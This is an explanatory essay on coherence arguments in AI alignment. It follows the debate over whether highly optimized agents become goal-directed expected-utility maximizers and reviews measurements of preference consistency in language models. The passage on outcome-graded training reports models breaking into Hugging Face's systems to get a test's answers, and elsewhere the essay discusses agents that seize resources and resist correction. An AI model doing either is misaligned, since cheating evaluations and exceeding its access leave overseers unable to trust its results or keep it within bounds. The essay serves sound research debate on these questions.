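Bales describes a possible example of harmless incoherence. An agent would pay a penny to avoid a risk of some terrible outcome, whether that risk is 10%, 1%, 0.1%, or any smaller positive probability. This violates continuity, but no series of trades guarantees the agent a loss. An AI that regards infinite suffering as infinitely bad might behave this way. A swindler could promise it an infinite benefit for £100, but it would have to consider whether he was lying and whether the money could do more good elsewhere.

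Yudkowsky and alexei discuss the last item on Yudkowsky's list in the companion page. They give two reasons to expect strong, general optimization in any agent powerful enough to affect humanity's survival, either of which would be enough. The practical ways of building such an agent involve a great deal of this optimization, and an agent that powerful would probably optimize itself. Yudkowsky put the probability that such an agent will have undergone this optimization at 75%. The figure excludes the step from being optimized to appearing coherent, so it is not his estimate for the whole argument. It is also hard to interpret, because people have already optimized many known algorithms heavily for their particular tasks, and the page does not define how much optimization counts as strong or general.

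Given these doubts, Yudkowsky warns against making coherence a "load bearing premise" of a safety method without other safeguards, because a method should not fail catastrophically if an unknown decision theory turns out to be better. He also thinks developers who wanted an incoherent agent for safety reasons could perhaps build one, though with difficulty. They would have to preserve the incoherence through their own training process, the agent's changes to itself, and its creation of any new agents.

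### Does an incoherent agent have reason to reform?

*What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), an AI Impacts page written primarily by Katja Grace, points out that being vulnerable to a loss does not by itself change an agent. Without outside intervention, the agent must be able to detect the inconsistency, which may be spread across all its preferences, and to alter those preferences. The realistic chance of loss must be large enough to make the problem a priority. The agent must also take the loss as a reason to reform, which Grace doubts is automatic.

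Suppose an agent treats an apple as worth exactly $1 and also exactly $2. It will trade $2 for an apple and then the apple for $1. An observer sees that it has lost a dollar, but the agent could conclude that $1 is as good as $2, since it considers both trades fair. Yudkowsky avoids this problem in the taxi example by assuming a consistent preference for money. His argument is therefore better at explaining how a mostly coherent agent removes its remaining inconsistencies than how a thoroughly incoherent one would start to become coherent.

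Programmers could repair the inconsistencies instead, but they would be trying to make the agent's preferences match their own, so the agent would become only as coherent as their preferences are. Grace concludes that there is some pressure toward coherence, but that it may often be too weak to matter.

Bales reaches a similar conclusion by weighing benefits against drawbacks. He grants that developers' work, competition between systems and the use of AI to improve AI would all make exploitable behavior less common, but he doubts that they would eliminate it. Company boards, for example, face intense competition, and many decide by majority vote. Suppose Alice ranks three plans Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. Two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. The board's preferences are circular although each member's are consistent. Voting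 survives anyway, presumably because such circles rarely do much harm or because voting has other advantages.

Yudkowsky could reply that companies have not undergone enough optimization, which fits his view that they are not efficient. But if every surviving inconsistency counts as evidence of too little optimization, no observation could refute the claim that sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent. Testing the claim requires a way to tell how optimized an agent is without checking how coherent it looks.

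According to Bales, coherent preferences also protect an agent less than they might seem to. To run a money pump, an adversary has to know the agent's preferences and be able to offer the right trades. An adversary who can do that may find it easier to lie or use threats, which also work on coherent agents. Losses can also arise without an adversary, as with the taxis, but Bales thinks they justify only limited protection.

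Removing inconsistencies takes computation, as well as effort that developers could have spent on other abilities. If an incoherent AI designs its own successor, making the successor coherent can also create a new way to waste resources, by the designer's standards. Suppose the designer prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A coherent successor must lack one of these preferences, and might prefer A to C instead. It would then give up resources to exchange C for A, which the designer considers a change for the worse.

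Bales therefore expects optimization to move advanced AI toward expected-utility maximization, but not necessarily all the way. The effect should be strongest in common situations and where exploitation is a serious risk. He mentions that an AI might behave like a maximizer in most of its dealings with humans, which is close to what Yudkowsky predicts. His objections thus weaken Yudkowsky's claim much less than they weaken the stronger claim.

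The essay *Contra “Strong Coherence”* doubts whether training produces agents with a single fixed utility function. A commenter on it suggested that agents might settle the conflicts they notice among things they care about, but not adopt one utility function for everything, because that would override preferences they already have. Another commenter replied that such agents might still build separate systems that do maximize utility.

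### Measurements on trained models

Researchers have begun to measure coherence in language models, but they do not all mean the same thing by it. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied how consistent a model's errors are. They gave models the same question at least 30 times and split the error into bias, the part that is the same each time, and variance, the part that changes from one attempt to the next:

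error = bias² + variance.

"Error-incoherence" is variance divided by total error. A model that always gives the same wrong answer scores 0. The measure can rise while a model improves. If bias² falls from 0.30 to 0.05 and variance from 0.10 to 0.05, total error drops from 0.40 to 0.10, but error-incoherence rises from 25% to 50%.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Error-incoherence rose with the length of the models' reasoning. Even among answers to the same science question, the longer half had more error-incoherence and about the same accuracy. Larger Qwen3 models had less error-incoherence on easy questions and tended to have more on the hardest, though that trend was noisy. Combining several answers reduced error-incoherence. Hägele and colleagues infer that failures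 of future AI may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

*Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, an online critique, objects that the researchers confused their technical measure with the ordinary meaning of incoherence. One of the researchers agreed in a reply that the term had caused confusion and that some of the writing had overstated the implications, and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the results also fit an explanation that has nothing to do with the models. Either way, variance in errors is different from vulnerability to money pumps, because an agent that took the same three taxi rides every day would have an error-incoherence of zero.

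Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, came closer to Yudkowsky's sense of the word. They asked 23 language models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They then estimated how often the choices among three randomly picked outcomes formed a circle. Choosing at random would produce a circle a quarter of the time, since two of the eight possible patterns are circular. The rate fell as models became more capable, and was below 1% for the largest models.

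The more capable models also valued gambles closer to the average utility of their outcomes. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest estimated utility a little over 60% of the time. These results fit Yudkowsky's prediction, but they do not show that losses drove the improvement, because the models were stating preferences and lost nothing by being inconsistent. The researchers also treated more decisive answers as a sign of completeness, but a forced choice between two options cannot by itself distinguish indifference from a preferential gap.

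Mazeika and colleagues treated the remaining inconsistency as random noise around a single ranking. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested that assumption on seven open-weight models. The models compared city populations, the half-lives of isotopes, jokes, and people whom a runaway car might kill. Suppose a model picks X over Y 70% of the time and Y over Z 80% of the time. If one ranking with independent noise explains its choices, it should pick X over Z at least 80% of the time. The models broke this rule more often than chance would explain on every task, even when the wording and order of the options stayed fixed.

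A model can break the rule without having circular preferences. One that picked X over Z only 60% of the time would break it but still favor X over Y, Y over Z and X over Z. Some preferences were circular, though: GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. Chawla and colleagues propose that a model has several consistent rankings and uses different ones on different occasions, which would make it resemble Bales's company board. On the car dilemmas, they estimated the equivalent of 4.89 rankings for DeepSeek-R1 14B and 1.00 for Gemma 4 31B. Gemma's estimate for the jokes was 3.12, so a model can be consistent about one subject and not another.

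*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) reports the most direct test of exploitable choices. Twelve models chose between investment portfolios, each with a stated expected return and level of risk, and answered with a single letter. Every model got a perfect score for rejecting portfolios with a lower return and a higher risk. Scores for transitivity, where 1 means no circular preferences (such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A), ranged from 0.857 for Claude 4.5 Haiku to 1.000 for four of the models. Each question came in a separate session, so no model faced a series of trades in which circular preferences could lose it money.

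The models did worse when something irrelevant changed. Given two identical portfolios, they should choose each letter equally often, but nine of the twelve scored below 0.1 out of 1 because they strongly favored one letter. People can easily predict this inconsistency, and it does the models no harm because the portfolios are the same, so it is a real case of Yudkowsky's first loophole. Adding a third portfolio that was worse than both others also changed the odds of choosing between the original two. On a scale where 1 means no change and 0.5 means that the odds changed by a factor of three, the models' averages ranged from 0.122 to 0.920. The third portfolio mostly affected how strongly a model preferred one of the original two, and could reverse its choice only when it valued the two almost equally.

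Buchanan and Foster then trained two versions of Llama 3.1 8B to follow utility functions they chose, one almost indifferent to risk and the other more averse to it.

| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Identical portfolios | Transitivity | Worse third portfolio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 0.836 | 0.994 | 0.920 |
| Almost indifferent to risk | 0.994 | 1.000 | 0.948 |
| More averse to risk | 0.987 | 0.958 | 0.800 |

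Programmers can remove some inconsistencies this way, as Yudkowsky expects. But the more risk-averse version became less transitive and more sensitive to an irrelevant option, even though its training directly targeted a consistent utility function. Ordinary training has no such target, and corrects an inconsistency only if that inconsistency lowers the model's score.

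## Whether an agent that appears coherent must pursue goals

An agent could avoid every exploitable loss and still not be trying to achieve anything. Rohin Shah made this point in a 2018 essay arguing that coherence does not imply goal-directed behavior, which he understood roughly as behavior that looks aimed at bringing about certain outcomes across many circumstances. He relied on an intuitive sense of the term and did not define it formally.

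Shah accepted most of Yudkowsky's reasoning about what people can foresee. He agreed that powerful agents will look to us like expected-utility maximizers, but he did not think this alone was a reason for alarm. The usual worry is that a machine with a slightly wrong goal would gather resources and resist correction to achieve it. Shah thought such dangers came from having a goal, or from explicitly maximizing a reward, and that an agent could be coherent without either.

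### A utility function for every policy

A policy is a complete rule for behavior, which assigns an action to every possible history of the world so far. Take any policy at all, and let h be a history and a an action. Then define

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

An agent that follows the policy scores 1 at every step, which is the maximum, so it maximizes U. The same construction works for every other policy, including pointless ones.

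The formula needs a small fix if the agent can be shut down. Suppose following the policy leads to shutdown after three steps, for a total score of 3. An agent could instead avoid the shutdown by departing from the policy on the third step, then follow it for ten more steps and score 12. Maximizing U would then mean breaking the policy. A commenter who had helped write an earlier version of the construction pointed out that giving the agent 0 forever after its first departure solves the problem. Departing on the third step then scores only 2, less than the 3 for following the policy throughout.

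The construction gives a score of 1 to each ride taken by the taxi passenger who pays $150 to go from Berkeley to Berkeley, and a score of 0 to staying at home. The circular trip is then what the passenger wanted most, and the fares are its price. Grace (2021) gives a more familiar case in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. Someone who pays to fly to Paris and pays again to fly home has less money and is back where they started, but the airline has not exploited them if they wanted to spend some time in Paris.

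Shah's own examples are stranger: a robot that constantly twitches, an agent that always chooses the option beginning with the letter A, and an agent that follows a randomly generated policy. Each maximizes its own version of U, and it is hard to say what exploiting any of them would mean. Some readers thought the twitching robot might be dangerous, since it could seize resources to keep itself twitching. Shah agreed that a robot trying to maximize its twitching would be a threat, but his robot is only a random number generator connected to some motors. If it breaks down, it stops twitching, and the utility function that matches its behavior is one that assigned a 1 to breaking down at that moment.

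Shah fully agreed that nobody would build a powerful AI to behave like this, but he pointed out that this is a fact about people and the things they build, and does not follow from any theorem about preferences. He also did not think that intelligence alone rules out such agents, since a machine could contain an excellent model of the world that has no effect on what it does.

He later added a thought experiment about an AI that can predict everything in its world with certainty. If a powerful machine with a bad goal is dangerous in our world, it should be dangerous there too. But that world contains no lotteries, so the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms require little more than transitive preferences. Hardly anyone would conclude that an AI threatens humanity because it prefers A to C whenever it prefers A to B and B to C.

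### World-histories and world-states

The construction depends on what counts as an outcome. The expected-utility theorems apply to any set of outcomes, and whoever uses them has to choose the set. Shah's U scores world-histories, which are whole sequences of states and actions over time. If the outcomes are instead world-states, which are snapshots of the world at one moment, the passenger again ends up worse off, in Berkeley with $150 less than they started with.

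Shah objects to insisting on world-states because nothing in the theorems requires it and because snapshots leave out much of what people care about. Someone who wants to play a great song all the way through, for example, would not be satisfied with playing only the last note while falsely believing they had played the rest.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, took the point further in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019). His example is an author who wants at least one person to read their book every year for the next thousand years. The state of the world in any single year may not contain enough information to determine whether the author succeeded, because records can disappear or be false.

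Ngo also noticed a gap between the theorems and the use that Yudkowsky makes of them. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms concern hypothetical choices, all at one time, between lotteries with known odds. Yudkowsky's claim concerns what observers see an agent do over time, when the agent is unsure of the odds. Someone has to extend the definition of coherence to cover this, and Ngo could not find an extension that worked. If preferences are over histories, any record of behavior is coherent, as Shah had shown. If they are over states, an observer can still excuse anything:

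- The agent may be indifferent between all outcomes, in which case every choice is as good as any other.
- The agent may have begun with peculiar beliefs that made each of its actions look best. Observers see only a limited number of its actions, so some set of beliefs will always fit.
- The agent never returns to quite the same state. The passenger arrives back in Berkeley slightly older, perhaps sunburned, and with memories of the trip, and no axiom forbids caring enormously about such differences.

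Common sense rules out all three excuses. We ignore the sunburn, assume reasonable beliefs, and doubt that a capable agent is indifferent to nearly everything. Ngo accepts that people reason this way, but the claim then depends on human judgments about which features of the world matter, which the theorems don't cover. He preferred to drop formal coherence as a predictor of behavior and talk instead about goal-directedness, which is at least openly subjective. He later added a note that he was no longer confident his two definitions were useful, though he stood by the overall argument.

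A commenter in a later discussion suggested a better criterion: coherence arguments apply only if the agent cares about the future, but it need not care about one particular moment. The author who wants a thousand years of readers has a goal spread over many future moments and can still waste money pursuing it. The arguments fail when an agent's preferences about its immediate actions outweigh its preferences about what happens afterwards. On this view, the book and the song show that defining goals over snapshots is too narrow, but they don't make the twitching robot any more typical.

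### What becomes of Yudkowsky's claim

If every possible behavior is coherent, the prediction that optimized agents will appear coherent is true but rules nothing out. Wei Dai, who has written widely on decision theory, proposed a way to give it content. He would count two histories as the same outcome unless some optimization process likely to exist in our world would distinguish between them. Probably no programmer or training process would distinguish between histories that differ only in the exact order of a robot's twitches. Those histories then count as the same outcome, and no utility function over these outcomes can favor one order over another. Programmers do care about $150, so the circular taxi ride counts as a waste.

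This fits the Arbital page well, since Yudkowsky expects programmers, training and selection to do much of the repairing. Ngo replied that once someone argues from particular facts about which goals to expect, appealing to coherence adds little. That is a fair objection to using coherence to infer goals, but Yudkowsky's narrower prediction, that people will not catch the agent in large and obvious waste, still has content under Wei Dai's definition.

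Another critic objected that Shah's construction works only with a trivial idea of what an agent can waste. The critic argued that even a bacterium searching for food has limited resources, so a theorem about using them efficiently should yield testable predictions about it. Shah agreed, saying that it is often easy to see what counts as a resource for a particular system, and that the theorems then have real content. He was attacking a much more abstract argument, which concludes that an AI is dangerous from the fact that it is intelligent alone.

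Shah took Yudkowsky to be arguing that anyone who knows an agent is intelligent can infer that it maximizes expected utility. Wei Dai doubted that Yudkowsky had ever argued this. Yudkowsky explicitly allows for a powerful agent that has not gone through much optimization and so might not look coherent. Shah replied that Yudkowsky's page treats such agents as unlikely, that he would still bet at even odds that he had captured the gist, and that many people in AI safety seemed to believe the argument whether or not Yudkowsky did.

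Wei Dai's reading of the page is better, because the page makes its claim conditional on strong and general optimization. Even so, we can't infer that an agent pursues goals because it appears coherent. Replacing "intelligent" with "highly optimized" supports that inference only if the optimization favored agents that care about outcomes, and coherence doesn't show that it did.

### Agents that already have goals

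Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of AI alignment, reviewed Shah's essay and thought he had refuted a claim Yudkowsky was not making. On Kosoy's reading, coherence arguments begin with an agent that has goals and show that expected utility is the right mathematical model for it. Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* has the same structure, as Shah had noted. It defines an artificial intelligence as a system that tries to accomplish goals, then argues that such a system will come to maximize a utility function.

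Shah did not dispute this version. He said that the theorems describe how a goal-directed agent should think, and that he wrote the essay because readers of Yudkowsky's work came away believing the theorems also proved that an AI would have goals. Kosoy agreed that they do not prove this, and added that even for agents with goals, the theorems are too weak to be of much use without further assumptions.

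The two disagreed more about whether people could build very capable AI that lacks goals. Shah gave Google Maps as an example of a program that plans well without trying to acquire resources or protect itself. Kosoy replied that Google Maps works entirely within a model of the world that its programmers gave it. A general intelligence would have to build its own model, and a sufficiently sophisticated model would include the fact that resources are useful for almost any plan. Leaving the final step to a person would not help much if the plan was too complicated for the person to understand and they followed it blindly.

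Ronny Fernandez tried to connect expected utility with goals in a different way. In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, he grants that every object maximizes some utility function and asks when it is useful to model one as a maximizer. To predict the twitching robot, someone could write a short program that prints "twitch" repeatedly, or one that simulates the world, works out the consequences of every possible movement, and picks the movement that U ranks highest. The second program would be far longer and predict nothing extra. But a chess engine is much easier to predict by asking what move would help it win than by working through its code by hand. Fernandez suggests that a system seems goal-directed to us when treating it as a maximizer is our best way to predict it.

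His test bears on the last step in Yudkowsky's argument, that people should reason about a coherent-looking agent as if it were coherent. The fact that some utility function fits an agent gives them no reason to do so. They could write down Shah's U only after they knew what the agent would do, so it cannot help them predict anything.

Shah thought the test was close to the ordinary idea of a goal but too broad to support an argument about danger. He noted that some of his relatives can explain their laptops no better than by saying the machines want things, yet those laptops pose no risk of taking over the world. A commenter replied that a mouse also has goals without being a threat, and that a system is more dangerous the more powerful the optimizer described by its best model. The test also has a practical weakness. Designers would have to work out much of a proposed AI's behavior to learn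 whether expected utility is the best model of it, and by then they could check directly for whatever worried them.

### Pressure on an agent's real preferences

Katja Grace accepted Shah's logic but denied that it settled the matter, because an argument can bear on how likely a behavior is without ruling anything out. She also thought it irrelevant that an observer can invent a utility function that makes an agent look coherent, because coherence depends on whether the agent's behavior fits its actual preferences and beliefs.

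Grace imagines an assistant that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that includes morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now cannot attend the classes and pays $6 a week for something worse than the original $5 membership. If the assistant wanted this exact series of purchases, it has nothing to fix. But if it wants its owner to have a membership, a better membership and more money, and weighs these against one another differently each time, it has a reason to change by its own standards. If it does change, its purchases will too.

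She compares this with two couples sitting in parked cars. The first couple is happy to stay there. The second is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but the second car will probably drive off once the couple settles their argument.

Grace expects such reforms to make an agent more goal-directed on average. It would be odd for them to turn an agent interested in money or clicks into a twitching robot. An agent that trades red balls for anything between ten and fifteen blue ones is more likely to settle on a fixed rate of twelve than to start valuing one particular sequence of trades. With a fixed rate it wastes less, so it moves the world further in whatever direction it favors. Similarly, a company that keeps rotating three chief executives with different plans gets less done than it would under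 any one of them.

She does not claim to know how strong this pressure is. After hundreds of thousands of years, people still make inconsistent choices in the Allais problem, and an agent with nothing like preferences might be under no such pressure at all.

Ngo replied that Grace had not explained what these internal preferences are. She tried to define them as a tendency to act in favor of certain outcomes, but that is a fact about behavior, so Shah's construction applies to it. Ngo compared expected utility to health points in computer games. Someone could prove theorems about health points, and the points have some connection to real health, since people do die when they suffer enough damage. Another commenter said that a theory of health points would be wonderful for doctors deciding whom to treat first. Ngo agreed, but he would not want anyone to use it to design an artificial liver.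 He thought that planning AI systems in terms of utilities was a similar mistake.

His objection is serious for anyone who wants to measure preferences inside a machine, but it weakens Grace's main point less. The two couples differ in a way that affects what they will do next, even if nobody has a general theory of such differences.

Shah replied that Grace had assumed the part he was disputing. He agreed that coherence arguments apply to an agent that already cares about fairly simple things. He denied only that they could show that an intelligent system must care about things. As an example, he said that a superintelligent expert system, a program that applies rules collected from human specialists, might not care about anything. He also thought it was questionable whether GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, cared about anything.

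In the discussion that followed, Grace distinguished between having goals weakly and having them strongly, and the two found they mostly agreed. Coherence may push an agent with weak, conflicting goals toward pursuing some of them systematically. Neither knew how strong the push would be, and both doubted that it would affect an agent with no goals at all. Grace's summary for AI Impacts, written two weeks after her essay, takes the same position.

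### Training that grades outcomes

The dispute resumed in 2026, when a commenter who appears to be Yudkowsky asked under Shah's essay whether the objection was as bad as it looked. He wrote that coherence was never supposed to come from logic alone. Almost any reinforcement learning environment that scores later outcomes will give low scores to strategies that go around in circles, he argued, and evolution similarly selects against them in animals. An agent could in principle value a circular history above everything else, but training would eliminate that preference because it wastes effort and earns no reward.

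He cited an incident that OpenAI (2026) had disclosed in July, in which its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to get the answers to a test they were taking. He argued that models with arbitrary preferences about their every step would have been too disorganized to carry out the break-in.

One respondent divided the argument into two steps: showing that an agent cares about outcomes, then arguing that such an agent will be dangerous if it is very capable. Training that grades outcomes is a good reason to accept the first step, and the respondent strongly expected future AIs to care about little else. But that reason comes from how companies train AI, and coherence enters the argument only after the first step is established. The respondent added that Yudkowsky's earlier writing had tended to take the first step for granted, and that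 the lack of a proof leaves room for researchers to look for other ways of building AI.

Another commenter thought the title of Shah's essay was false and misleading, because today's training comes close to maximizing reward and Shah had never denied that reward maximizers were a problem. Someone else defended the title, arguing that if "better" means better by the agent's own preferences, no theorem can show that those preferences concern the future. If it means better at bringing about future outcomes, the conclusion is true by definition.

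Shah's forecast is closer to Yudkowsky's than readers might expect from the argument. By the time he answered Kosoy, he thought that deep reinforcement learning would probably produce strongly goal-directed systems. The Hugging Face incident supports that forecast, but it is weaker evidence about where goals come from, because the test had given the models something to achieve.

Grading agents by outcomes also removes only the preferences that lower their grades. An agent might have preferences about how it gets its results and still score as well, or nearly as well. *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will...*, a recent essay, uses Shah's construction to describe such agents. It starts with a trading program that maximizes only profit. A second program gets a utility of 1 for copying the first whenever the first would do something legal, and for making no trades whenever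 the first would break the law. Anything else gets 0. The second program maximizes expected utility as faithfully as the first, but its utility function favors obeying the law.

Such an agent is hard to train because outcomes are much easier to grade than conduct. Profits arrive every day, while a court may take years to decide whether a trade was legal. The essay suggests training an unrestricted agent and then teaching another to imitate it except where it misbehaves, which would very roughly double the cost. Companies might accept that because they do not want an agent that breaks the law or wrecks their systems in pursuit of a target. The method becomes riskier as AI improves, since a sufficiently capable unrestricted agent could do serious harm before the imitator is trained.
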